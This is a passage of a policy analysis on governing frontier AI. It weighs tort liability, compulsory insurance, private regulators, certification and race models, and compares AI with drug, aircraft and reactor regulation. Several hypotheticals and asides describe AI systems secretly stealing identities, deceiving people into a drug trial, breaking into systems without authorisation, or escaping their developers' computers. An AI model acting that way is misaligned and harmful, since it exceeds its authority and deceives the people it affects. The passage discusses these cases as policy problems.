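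**Running costs.** Shavell (2012) showed that the negligence rule, under which careless injurers pay, has an inherent cost advantage over regulation, because courts examine a firm's conduct only after something has gone wrong, while inspectors must also check firms that never harm anyone. But lawsuits are an expensive way to compensate victims. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, cites estimates that about half of what American defendants pay reaches the victims, compared with 85% in the federal scheme for vaccine injuries. Overall, running costs favour liability only weakly, because there are so few frontier developers to inspect.

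In Shavell's model, combining liability with safety regulation is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would need on its own, because fear of lawsuits leads the riskier firms to exceed it. Liability alone is best only if victims always sue and firms can always pay. If lawsuits are rare enough or firms poor enough, no firm does more than the standard requires, and liability adds nothing. For frontier AI, small, traceable accidents are close to the case where liability alone is best, while catastrophes are close to the case where it adds nothing.

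### The judgment-proof problem in numbers

Suppose a precaution costs 30 and cuts the chance of a harm of 1,000 from 10% to 5%. Expected harm falls from 100 to 50, so the precaution saves society more than it costs. But a firm with assets of 400 cannot lose more than that, so its expected damages fall only from 40 to 20, and it will not spend 30 to save 20. The firm would need assets above 600 for the precaution to save it money. Shavell (1986) analyzed this effect in general form in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Even a firm that could pay in full would skip the precaution if victims sued less than 60% of the time.

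The result also depends on the legal rule. Under strict liability, an injurer pays damages however careful it was, while under negligence it pays them only if it took less care than the court expected. The table shows the costs for the firm with assets of 400, including the 30 it spends if it takes the precaution.

| Rule | Expected cost without the precaution | Expected cost with it | What the firm does |
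|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, no insurance | 40 | 50 | Skips it |
| Negligence, if the court expects the precaution | 40 | 30 | Takes it |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer can observe care | 100 | 80 | Takes it |
| Compulsory full insurance, insurer cannot observe care | 100 | 130 | Skips it |

The firm would not buy full insurance voluntarily, because a fair premium would be 100 and most of that would cover losses that bankruptcy would otherwise shift to the victims. Compulsory insurance solves this problem only if the insurer can see whether the firm takes the precaution and lower the premium to 50 when it does. An insurer that cannot see this charges 100 either way, which can make matters worse. For example, an uninsured firm with assets of 700 would take the precaution because it would save 35, but it would stop once it was fully insured by a company that could not check.

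Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, drew the same distinction and added that compulsory insurance can shut out firms with few assets whose business would have been worthwhile.

### Making liability the core

The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to rely mainly on strict liability to manage the risks of AI. In *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025), he argues that legislators must agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write rules, whereas courts can wait and make developers pay for the harm that occurs. He prefers strict liability to negligence liability because courts ask only narrow questions when deciding whether someone was negligent. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to ask whether AI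 developers followed established safety practices, not whether they should have built the system at all.

In the example in the table above, negligence gives firms with assets as low as 300 a reason to take precautions, but only those that courts already recognise. Strict liability encourages firms to develop new precautions, but only if they have more assets. Established AI safety practices may not be good enough, so Weil's preference for strict liability makes sense for the richest developers, but less sense for start-ups.

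Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, to close a gap in liability law. If a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable business and it secretly steals people's identities by email, the user could not have foreseen the theft, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer neglected. The bill would make the developer liable if a human could be sued for the same conduct and neither the user nor any company that had modified the model intended or could have foreseen it. It would not help the hospitals in Larkfield's case, because the attacker in that case intends the harm.

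A court cannot collect more in damages than a company owns, so catastrophic risks require something beyond ordinary damages. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), Weil proposes punitive damages, meaning payments beyond the victims' losses, for near misses. In his hypothetical example, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial that causes each of them $100,000 in harm. Ordinary damages come to $10 million. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each victim receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

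American courts normally require malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and they distrust awards that are a large multiple of the victims' losses. They would have to change both practices to make such an award, which is 200 times the losses. The award also has to account for risky deployments that never lead to a near miss. If only one in ten such deployments ends in a lawsuit, a developer that expects to pay $2 billion if sued faces an expected cost of $200 million for a $2 billion risk, so the court would have to multiply the award by ten.

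One objection is that no jury can tell a 0.2% risk from a 0.02% one. Weil replies that regulators have to make the same estimate before any system has failed. He is right that both face this problem, but a regulator can require a safeguard on a rough judgement that it is worth its cost, whereas a jury must set a dollar amount, and a tenfold error in its risk estimate would turn $2 billion into $20 billion.

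Weil concedes a more serious difficulty, which is that developers can ignore the threat of punitive damages if a catastrophe is likely to come without any near misses first. He also accepts that liability cannot cover some indirect harms, such as those caused when one company's open weights help rivals catch up and lead another company to rush. He grants that laboratories may be unable to keep out hackers who work for a state. He would leave these problems to direct regulation.

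### Insurers as inspectors

Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, so that a developer has to satisfy an underwriter before it deploys. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, develops this idea. Insurers can inspect clients, charge them less for good practice, fund safety research and refuse coverage. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss, so it improves safety only if the insurers' efforts outweigh that effect.

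Trout expects insurance for the largest AI companies to do more good by correcting bad judgment and incentives than by ensuring they can pay damages, because $20 billion of cover changes little for a company with hundreds of billions in assets. Founders tend to be overconfident, companies race for market share, and each one underinvests in safety research that its rivals could copy. An underwriter who has to price the risk of disaster is less likely to share a founder's optimism.

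Trout warns against a broad insurance mandate that makes many firms insure many small risks for around $100 million each. He expects that insurers would compete on price, exclude catastrophes and wait to see what happened. He would instead require the few frontier developers to buy at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, including biological attacks and the failure of critical infrastructure. He would bar them from using a "pure captive", an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, because it would reproduce the parent's judgement.

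Ordinary insurers would probably not sell such policies, so Trout suggests that the developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, as nuclear power companies did. Each member would help pay for the others' accidents, so each would have a reason to want the others inspected, and the mutual could borrow engineers from its members. If the companies failed to agree, the government could make the insurance industry pool the risk. Either way, one insurer would cover the whole field, and it could invest in safety without a competitor taking the benefit.

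Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers can price the risk of a particular AI company, given how much trouble they have had with cyberattacks. Trout answers that a government agency would struggle too, and that a mutual would at least have access to the developers' own experts. This is a fair reply to anyone who would give the job to an agency, but it does not show that either would do it well. If the mutual cannot distinguish careful members from careless ones, the developers are in the situation described in the last row of the table. An insurer that can lose at most $2 billion also has no financial reason to distinguish a $2 billion disaster from a $1 trillion one. Trout replies that the measures that prevent the smaller disaster should often help to prevent the larger one.

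Insurers have so far shown little sign that they will take on this role unprompted. In 2025, according to Trout, brokers expected existing policies to pay for most of the AI losses then occurring, such as those from false answers or copyright claims. Few policies mentioned AI, however, and insurers began to exclude it as losses grew. Trout cites a November report that Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording, was about to issue exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance.

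Most catastrophes were already uninsured, because policies almost always exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Trout estimated from conversations with insurers that a few of them might cover catastrophic AI risk up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber policies. He expected no offers for coverage much above $500 million.

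In January 2026 governments had not yet decided on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) urged governments to approve or reject these requests quickly, and to buy AI only from frontier companies with explicit cover for AI risks. Exclusions give a developer some incentive to prevent losses, since it must bear them itself, but an insurer that has excluded a risk has no reason to inspect for it.

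### Competing private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose that the government set the goals of regulation and leave the methods to a market. The government would set a target, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license several private regulators that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field would have to hire one of these regulators but could switch to another. The regulators would write the detailed requirements, monitor their clients and have the power to fine them. They would compete on cost and convenience but not on safety, since all of them would have to meet the government's target to keep their licences.

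Hadfield and Clark hope that profit will draw talent and investment into better ways of checking AI, which public salaries and budgets cannot do. The licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act would also sit between company and state, but they would judge a framework the developer wrote, whereas Hadfield and Clark's regulators would set their own requirements.

Hadfield and Clark's scheme needs enough customers to keep several regulators in business, outcomes that the government can measure, and officials who are willing to revoke a licence. Frontier AI makes the first two difficult. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could watch five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies, but there are so few frontier developers that the regulators might outnumber them. They also warn that competition will be hard to sustain if only two or three companies build a given kind of AI. Selling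 the same services in many countries would enlarge the market, but most of the sales would be to the same few companies.

Officials can measure outcomes such as car crashes, but they cannot wait for a series of biological attacks to learn which regulator is lax. For this risk, Hadfield and Clark suggest that a government panel of experts should judge whether each testing company's methods justify high confidence that a model would not help terrorists. This is a sensible substitute, but it requires the technical expertise that governments were supposed to lack, and Hadfield and Clark accept that the state would still need some experts of its own.

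Private regulators could also be lenient with paying clients, as the credit-rating agencies were. Hadfield and Clark note that those agencies had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors. They also cite the Boeing 737 MAX as a warning, because the US aviation authority left much of the checking to the manufacturer and had too little money to supervise it. They argue that rival regulators would have an interest in exposing one that cheated, and that industry fees would cover part of the cost of oversight. Both cases suggest that private regulation works only as well as the public body overseeing it. Brundage and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

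### Certification in exchange for protection from lawsuits

Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposes a voluntary version of Hadfield and Clark's private regulation. A developer that opts in must meet a private certifier's safety standards and pass a yearly audit. In return, nobody can sue the developer for harm that its customers cause by misusing its models, unless it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It can still be sued on other grounds, including over a model that escapes from its own computers. The government can revoke the licence of a certifier it finds negligent, and every developer with that certifier then loses its protection at once. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid a certifier known to be lax.

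Ball thinks courts are badly suited to governing frontier AI, partly because victims sue whoever has the most money, even if someone else is more to blame. In 2025 a Chinese start-up sold Manus, an AI agent with few safeguards that ran partly on an Anthropic model. Ball argues that if Manus had done damage, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit. Juries without technical knowledge would then set the industry's first standards, in whatever order the cases arrived.

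*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) argues that when courts make mistakes, the risk of lawsuits discourages useful activity. If society gains more from the activity than the firms do, it can be better to set safety standards in advance and let firms that comply pay reduced damages or none.

The bargain can also work for a firm with limited assets. Suppose that the harm in the numerical example comes from misuse, and that certification is free but requires the precaution. The firm with assets of 400 would join, because the precaution costs 30 and joining removes expected damages of 40. If victims sued only half the time, its expected damages would be 20 and it would stay out. Ball's scheme therefore relies on a credible threat of the lawsuits it is meant to replace, and developers have little reason to join where misuse is hard to trace.

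Victims lose the most. If Larkfield were certified and one of its customers attacked a hospital, the hospital could sue the attacker, whom it might never find, but not Larkfield. Ball compares AI with electricity and telephones, whose providers do not pay when customers use them to commit crimes, but he acknowledges that many of those industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. His comparison therefore supports replacing liability with binding rules more than replacing it with an optional certificate. Ball also allows for a weaker version, in which full protection would stop at, say, $500 million of damage. Above that, courts could presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care unless victims proved otherwise, or the protection could end altogether.

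Ball's plan and Weil's Rhode Island bill conflict less than the two writers' opinions of lawsuits suggest. The plan would protect developers from claims over deliberate misuse, while the bill deals with harm that no user intended, so a legislature could adopt both.

### Unknown risks and imperfect regulators

All these arguments depend on the size of the risk, which nobody knows. If the precaution in the example cut the chance of harm from 1% to 0.5%, instead of from 10% to 5%, it would save society 5 and cost 30, so a rule that required it would waste 25. Experts on AI disagree by much more than a factor of ten about the chance of a catastrophe. Economic theory can predict how a firm will respond to a given risk, but not how large the risk is. For ordinary accidents, liability avoids the need to estimate the risk beforehand, because the court can look at the damage. For a catastrophe that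 would bankrupt the developer, a legislator, an underwriter or a jury in a near-miss case has to make that estimate.

The quality of the regulator is also an open question. In Shavell's model, the regulator lacks information about individual firms but otherwise chooses the best standard it can, and every firm obeys. A real agency might require a precaution that costs 30 but cuts the risk only from 10% to 9%, for a net loss of 20. It might also have adopted that precaution at the suggestion of the largest company it supervises. Courts and insurers make mistakes too, so an imperfect regulator can still be worth having. But how often it errs, and in whose favour, depends on its staff, its budget and the pressure on it, none of which the model includes.

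## Formal models of competition, weak rules and captured regulators

In Shavell's model, each firm decides how careful to be without considering its competitors, but frontier developers do take competitors into account. With a rival only a month behind, Larkfield may drop precautions that it would gladly keep if the rival kept them too.

### Why racing developers cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. If the winner's safety level is s, its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and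 0 after a disaster. The number e, called enmity, measures how much a team minds losing.

Suppose two teams don't know their own or each other's capability, and μ and e both equal 1. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and there are no disasters, so each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then cuts its safety to 0.8, it wins 68% of the time and 80% of its wins avoid disaster, so its expected payoff rises to 0.544. The other team's falls to 0.32, which gives it a reason to cut safety as well. With n teams, they stop cutting at a safety level of μ/(en), which is 0.5 here. Each team still wins half the time, but half of the wins are disasters, so each has an expected payoff of only 0.25. With five teams, safety falls to 0.2 and the probability of disaster rises to 80%.

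A binding rule that holds both teams to complete safety leaves their chances of winning unchanged and doubles each team's expected payoff. A developer can therefore sincerely ask for a rule it would not follow alone. How much the rule matters depends on how much cutting corners helps a team win. If μ is 2 or more, capability matters so much that two teams choose complete safety without a rule.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information makes the race more dangerous. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two-thirds if each team learns its own capability, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks. The chance is also two-thirds if all the teams know each other's capabilities. However, teams in this model choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot respond to a rival's restraint.

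*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can observe each other and change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the further the leading firm gets ahead of it, the more likely a disaster that ends both firms' profits. Both firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high, the leader waits for safety knowledge to catch up, even without government orders. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

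This is the best theoretical support for David Sacks's advice that the leading laboratories should simply slow down. However, the firms in the model consider only their own profits, so they may race at a level of risk that the public would refuse. Restraint is also harder if a firm can hide its latest capabilities, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. A disclosure law could help, but only if rivals can see what a developer discloses. California keeps developers' summaries of risks from internal use confidential.

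In an earlier model, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is permanent and each firm learns that the other has stopped only after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both firms may race until disaster strikes, and they always do if they also have little trust in each other's rationality. When trust is moderate, a shorter delay can do harm because it gives each firm a reason to wait for the other to stop first. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that when the reward for being first is large enough, players race however large the shared catastrophe. That is plausible if a firm expects its rival to go ahead regardless, because by holding back it would lose the prize without preventing the disaster.

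### When a rule costs more than it saves

Forcing every developer to be careful is worthwhile only if the added safety outweighs the delay. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which careless firms move s times as fast as careful ones but lose everything with probability p. Over time, firms copy whichever strategy earns more.

When the prize is large and close, two conditions decide the outcome. If every firm is careless, prizes arrive s times as often but only a share 1 − p of them survive, so the firms as a group benefit from carelessness when s(1 − p) is above 1. A single firm has a stronger motive to be careless. A careless firm wins the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a careless one, while a careful firm wins half against a careful rival and nothing against a careless one. Carelessness therefore spreads whenever 3s(1 − p) is above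 1.

Suppose careless firms are 1.5 times as fast. The two thresholds for p are then 33% and 78%:

| Chance that a careless firm loses everything | Better for the firms as a group | What firms do without a rule | Effect of requiring care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Carelessness | Careless | Harmful |
| 33% to 78% | Care | Careless | Helpful |
| Above 78% | Care | Careful | None |

At a risk of 20%, for example, carelessness yields 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2 for every 1 from care, so a rule requiring care would reduce the firms' winnings by a sixth. At a risk of 60%, carelessness yields only 0.6, but firms are still careless. If the prize is far off, careful firms tend to do well without a rule, and in some cases the firms as a group would gain from taking more risks.

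These results leave out effects on anyone outside the race, though Han and colleagues found the same thresholds when a setback also hurt the other racers. If each setback at the 20% level also did outsiders harm worth more than two-thirds of what the firm stood to win, requiring care would be better than not requiring it. Users' gains from getting the technology sooner would weaken the case for requiring care. For a model like Larkfield's, where hospitals bear much of the harm, the range in which a rule does damage is probably narrower than the one in the table.

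A regulator would need to know both the speed advantage and the risk to tell which row applies. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for an arrangement that works without this knowledge. In their model, two firms can agree to be careful before they race. If one cheats, its partner or an outside institution slows it down. A firm that refuses to sign can be careless without penalty, but firms that sign and punish cheats will also be careless when they race against it.

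When risk was low in the simulations, firms that refused to sign the agreement did best, so it did not hold back useful risk-taking. At intermediate risk, firms that signed the agreement and punished signatories that broke it did best. Sanctioning all careless firms, whether or not they had signed, worked less well. Strong sanctions that cost little to impose suppressed carelessness even where it was useful, while costly sanctions left too much of it where it was harmful.

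The arrangement depends on detecting and punishing cheats. If punishment is weak, some firms sign and then cheat. Firms signed the White House accord, but it has no penalties, so the model gives little reason to expect much from it. California's SB 53 is closer to the model's arrangement, because the state can fine developers for breaking their own frameworks. The freedom to refuse to sign is harder to defend in practice, because a developer that refused could still endanger hospitals, whereas a careless firm in the model mostly endangers itself.

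*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tests a similar race on human players, and *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the test with language models.

### How a weak floor can lower safety

A rule can also fail by applying to the wrong company. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) consider a company that makes a general-purpose model and another that builds an application on it. The maker brings the model to a safety level x, and the builder then raises it to y. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue.

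In the simplest case, revenue equals y, the companies split it equally, and each company's cost is the square of what it adds. The maker adds x and earns a profit of y/2 − x², while the builder adds the remaining y − x and earns y/2 − (y − x)².

1. With no rule, the builder adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as the half unit of revenue it brings in. That happens when 2(y − x) = 1/2, so the builder adds 0.25. The maker expects this, and its profit of (x + 0.25)/2 − x² is highest at x = 0.25. Final safety is 0.5, and each company earns 0.25 − 0.0625 = 0.1875.
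2. Now a regulator requires the builder, but not the maker, to reach 0.45. If the maker invests nothing, the builder has to do all the work. It earns 0.225 − 0.2025 = 0.0225, which is still better than quitting. The maker earns 0.225, more than before, so it does invest nothing. Safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45.
3. Finally, the regulator requires 0.3 from the maker and 0.6 from the builder. Neither wants to do more than the minimum, so final safety is 0.6. Each company earns 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.21.

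The same formulas give the results of other floors:

| Floor | Maker's safety | Final safety | Maker's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| Builder 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.297 | 0 |
| Maker 0.3, builder 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Maker 0.5, builder 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Maker 0.8, builder 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

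With an equal split, a floor on the builder alone lowers safety only if it lies between 0.375 and 0.5. The maker ignores a lower floor, and a higher floor raises safety but leaves the builder worse off. Floors on both companies make both better off up to a point, but the last pair in the table leaves them worse off than they would be with no rule.

The companies could not reach 0.6 by a private promise. Once the maker had invested 0.3, the builder could stop at 0.55 and earn 0.2125 instead of 0.21. That would leave the maker with 0.185, less than it earns with no deal, so without the rule to make the builder's promise credible, the maker would not invest 0.3 in the first place.

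Laufer and colleagues prove that both effects are general in this simple model. As long as each company gets some of the revenue, some floor on the builder alone will lower safety, and some pair of slightly higher floors will benefit both companies. How much safety falls in the first case depends on how the companies split the revenue. In the paper's own example, the floor is 0.49 and the companies choose the split that maximizes their joint profit. The maker then takes about 88% of the revenue and still invests 0.245, so safety falls only from 0.5 to 0.49.

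The floor also backfires only if customers pay for safety. If they paid nothing for it, the companies would provide none without a rule, so a floor could not reduce it. The model assumes perfect compliance and leaves out harm to third parties, so a regulator cannot use it to decide how much safety to require. But it does give a reason for caution about proposals to regulate only the uses of AI. If a state sets modest safety rules for hospital software and none for the underlying AI model, the AI model's developer may leave the safety work to the software company.

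### The case against regulators

The models so far assume a well-meaning regulator. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire their own regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. A few firms gain a lot from a favourable rule while each member of the public loses a little, so the firms lobby harder. Often their main aim is to keep out newcomers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which in 40 years never let a new major airline into the American market.

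A licensing agency for AI could do the same. A disclosure law gives officials much less power to favour anyone, because companies don't need their permission. A captured agency can also approve whatever the largest companies submit. That may be little worse than self-governance, where those companies already decide what to release, although government approval could give customers false confidence.

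Even honest officials may know too little to regulate AI well. The Times Leader's editorial *Apply time-tested wisdom to new challenges from AI* doubts that many of them understand the models well. In Han and colleagues' example, an official who mistook a 20% risk for a 60% one would impose a harmful rule, believing it would help. Companies also have gaps in their knowledge, as their own models' unauthorised break-ins showed. Ignorance on both sides is a reason to make developers test their models and report what they find.

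Rules can also outlast their purpose, because the firms that have adapted to them and the officials who run them have reasons to defend them. Congress created the aeronautics board in 1938 and did not open the airline market until 1978. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider an AI law, but a useful law would lapse if Congress were deadlocked when that date arrived.

Finally, fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on small companies. Compliance costing $10 million a year would take 2% of revenue from a company with $500 million and 0.02% from one with $50 billion. Sacks makes this argument against Amodei's November plan, saying that big laboratories can absorb such costs but that the plan "does not work at all for the long tail of small custom models", as quoted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The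 World* (2026) recalls that he had already accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" in October 2025, before the plan. In August 2026 he called a proposed testing body a "DMV for AI", after the offices where American drivers queue for their licences.

Ya Libnan reports that AI safety advocates respond by pointing out that small models are risky too, especially those that users can download and strip of safeguards. This is a reason to regulate small developers, but it does not address the cost of regulation to them. The size thresholds in existing laws and bills do address that cost, because they exempt most custom models and most start-ups. Legislators cannot fully satisfy both concerns, since exempting small models leaves their risks unaddressed.

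The charge of capture also concerns companies' motives. Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) cites experts who think that Anthropic and OpenAI want public favour and a say in their own safety rules. An Anthropic spokesperson answered that the company had been calling for regulation for years. Laufer and colleagues suggest that companies may have a more innocent motive for seeking a rule, which is to hold others to their promises.

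One way to tell these motives apart is to look at how much a rule would burden the company that wants it. Amodei proposes a wait before a new model helps build its successor, which would bind whichever company had the strongest model, and his plan would leave developers open to lawsuits. Neither measure looks like an attempt to shut out rivals. Sacks's charge fits compulsory audits better, because they would cost Anthropic little relative to its revenue. He also objects that METR, an evaluator that Amodei wants to give access to the laboratories, is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". A law could address that by barring assessors with a financial interest in the developer, as Illinois does for auditors.

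Townhall's column names Meta as the competitor most exposed to a federal approval process. But it also reports that Meta made over $60 billion in profit last year, so Meta could easily pay for audits. Restrictions on open weights would hurt Meta much more than the cost of audits.

Product liability, which Sacks prefers, can coexist with regulation. The European Union's strict liability rules will apply alongside the AI Act. They start on December 9, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026).

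### Handing the lead to others

Sacks's other main argument is about China. "If we just pause all development, they will race ahead," he said, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. This argument counts against a national rule only if the rule slows domestic developers enough that they lose their lead, foreign developers keep up their pace, and losing the lead does more harm than the rule prevents.

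The size of the lead is uncertain. Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind, and Townhall's September column put Meta's about four months behind. Publishing a framework takes almost none of that time. A ten-week test before release delays sales, but the developer can keep working on its next model. Compulsory waits between generations, however, add up. If a developer that finishes a new generation every six months has to add three months each time, it falls a third of a month further behind its old schedule every month. It would lose a four-month lead in a year if its rivals kept their pace. The argument is therefore much stronger against compulsory pauses than against disclosure rules.

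Foreign developers might also slow down, because they depend on copying American models or because China's own filing rules hold them back. Sacks thinks China is very unlikely to join a global agreement, according to The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so a country that drops its rules may bring about the competition it fears. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls dropping rules for the sake of an arms race the "Regulation Sacrifice" and asks whether it really improves national security.

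The race model of Armstrong and colleagues can be used to check the third condition. Suppose that, in the two-team example, a law holds only one team to complete safety. The other team's best choice is then a safety level of about 0.82. The unregulated team wins two races in three instead of one in two, so the critics are right that the rule favours it. But the chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%, because a team can give up less safety and still beat a careful rival. The regulated team also gains, as its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

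This result requires the unregulated team to know about the rule and to want to avoid a disaster. It also assumes that a rival's victory is no worse than a disaster. Someone who would rather risk a disaster than see China win rejects that assumption, and on their view the result may not hold.

Open weights are harder to regulate than foreign companies, because a foreign company has to meet European rules to sell its model in Europe, while nobody can recall open weights once they are released. If an open model will match Larkfield's in four months, keeping Larkfield's off the market gives hospitals at most four months to repair their systems. They will use that time better if Larkfield lets them run the model on their own networks before releasing it.

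## How frontier models differ from drugs, aircraft and other regulated goods

An agency that kept Larkfield's model off the market until it passed a test would be treating it as American regulators already treat new medicines, airliners and nuclear reactors. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for research that underlies modern AI, wants the same for AI. In an interview covered in Tom's Guide's *'We would have been better off never developing it'*, he called for "something like the American FDA [Food and Drug Administration] for drugs". Companies would have to convince the regulator that a model does more good than harm. Hinton said the world had handled thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, by releasing it first and suing its maker later.

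Drug approval relies on features of drugs that frontier models mostly lack. Aircraft and nuclear reactors are more like frontier models in some ways.

### Approving a drug

Until 1938 an American company could sell a new drug without showing that it was safe. In 1937 one company sold a liquid version of a common treatment for strep throat after checking its flavour, appearance and smell, but not whether it was poisonous. The liquid contained a chemical used in antifreeze. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving AI models, reports that the FDA needed nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the remaining stock, and that more than 100 people had died by the time they finished. Congress then required companies to show that a drug was safe before selling it and, in 1962, that it worked.

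A company tests a drug in the laboratory and in animals, then in a few dozen people to find a safe dose, and finally in hundreds or thousands of patients. The large trials usually assign patients at random to the new drug or to a placebo or existing treatment, so that researchers can attribute a clear difference between the groups to the drug. FDA reviewers then take six to ten months to decide whether to approve it.

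Drug regulators can weigh benefits against harms because the company states what the drug is for. Side effects that would rule out a headache pill may be acceptable in a cancer treatment. Reviewers can count the failures in a trial, and the results still apply after launch because every pill sold contains the same molecule as the pills tested. If a danger appears later, the FDA can withdraw its approval. Companies carry out almost all recalls voluntarily, because continuing to sell a dangerous drug would ruin them.

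### Certifying an aircraft

An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers a design. They agree on a "certification basis", the list of requirements the design must meet, and on how to demonstrate each one. The maker then overloads parts and flies prototypes in extreme conditions. Under FAA guidance, a failure that would destroy the aircraft is acceptable only if engineers expect it to happen less than about once in a billion flight hours. Every aircraft must match the certified design, significant changes need approval, and the FAA can ground a fleet.

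*Certified Safe* counted only two deaths in American commercial aviation from 2010 to 2024, when there were more than ten million flights a year. A collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people, but a flaw in the airliner's design did not cause it.

The FAA has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to approve much of the work. The Boeing 737 MAX showed how this can fail. Boeing had put larger engines on an old design and added software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down automatically. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and let it move the tail about four times as far. The FAA officials who decided what pilots had to learn did not know about the change. MCAS also relied on a single sensor. When that sensor gave false readings, the software repeatedly forced the nose down, and crashes in October 2018 and March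 2019 killed 346 people. The FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months.

A 2020 congressional investigation found that Boeing employees representing the FAA had failed to pass on safety concerns, and that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers in Boeing's favour. Part of the problem was that the inspectors worked for the company they inspected. But an independent inspector would also have missed the danger if nobody had reported the change to MCAS.

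### Licensing a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses each American reactor for a particular site. The operator submits an analysis of possible accidents and the systems that would contain them, which the commission's engineers review. A first licence lasts up to 40 years. The operator can alter the plant without the commission's approval only if the change increases the risk of an accident no more than minimally. Government inspectors work full time at every operating plant, and the commission can order a shutdown.

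The nuclear industry also inspects itself. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The heads of the other companies see the grades, which aren't public, and the industry's mutual insurer considers them when setting premiums.

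The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping on duty, and further criticism from INPO then helped force out the utility's leaders. The political scientist Joseph Rees argued in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) that INPO had improved safety but depended on the NRC's power. The utilities had unusually good reasons to cooperate. An accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them, and most had regional monopolies, so they lost little by showing each other their problems. An accident at one AI company could also turn the public against the others, but AI companies do not have regional monopolies.

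| Condition | Drugs | Aircraft | Nuclear plants | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated use | Named diseases | Flight within set limits | Power from one site | Almost any task on a computer |
| Measurable failure | Harm to patients in trials | Failures per flight hour | Estimated accidents per year | No agreed measure of catastrophic risk |
| Fixed design | Same molecule in every pill | Significant changes need approval | Riskier changes need approval | Updates and new tools change it often |
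| Recall | Slow but possible | Grounding | Shutdown | Fast if hosted, impossible with open weights |
| Danger before release | Mostly to trial volunteers | Mostly to test crews | Low until fuel is loaded | Possible in training, testing and internal use |
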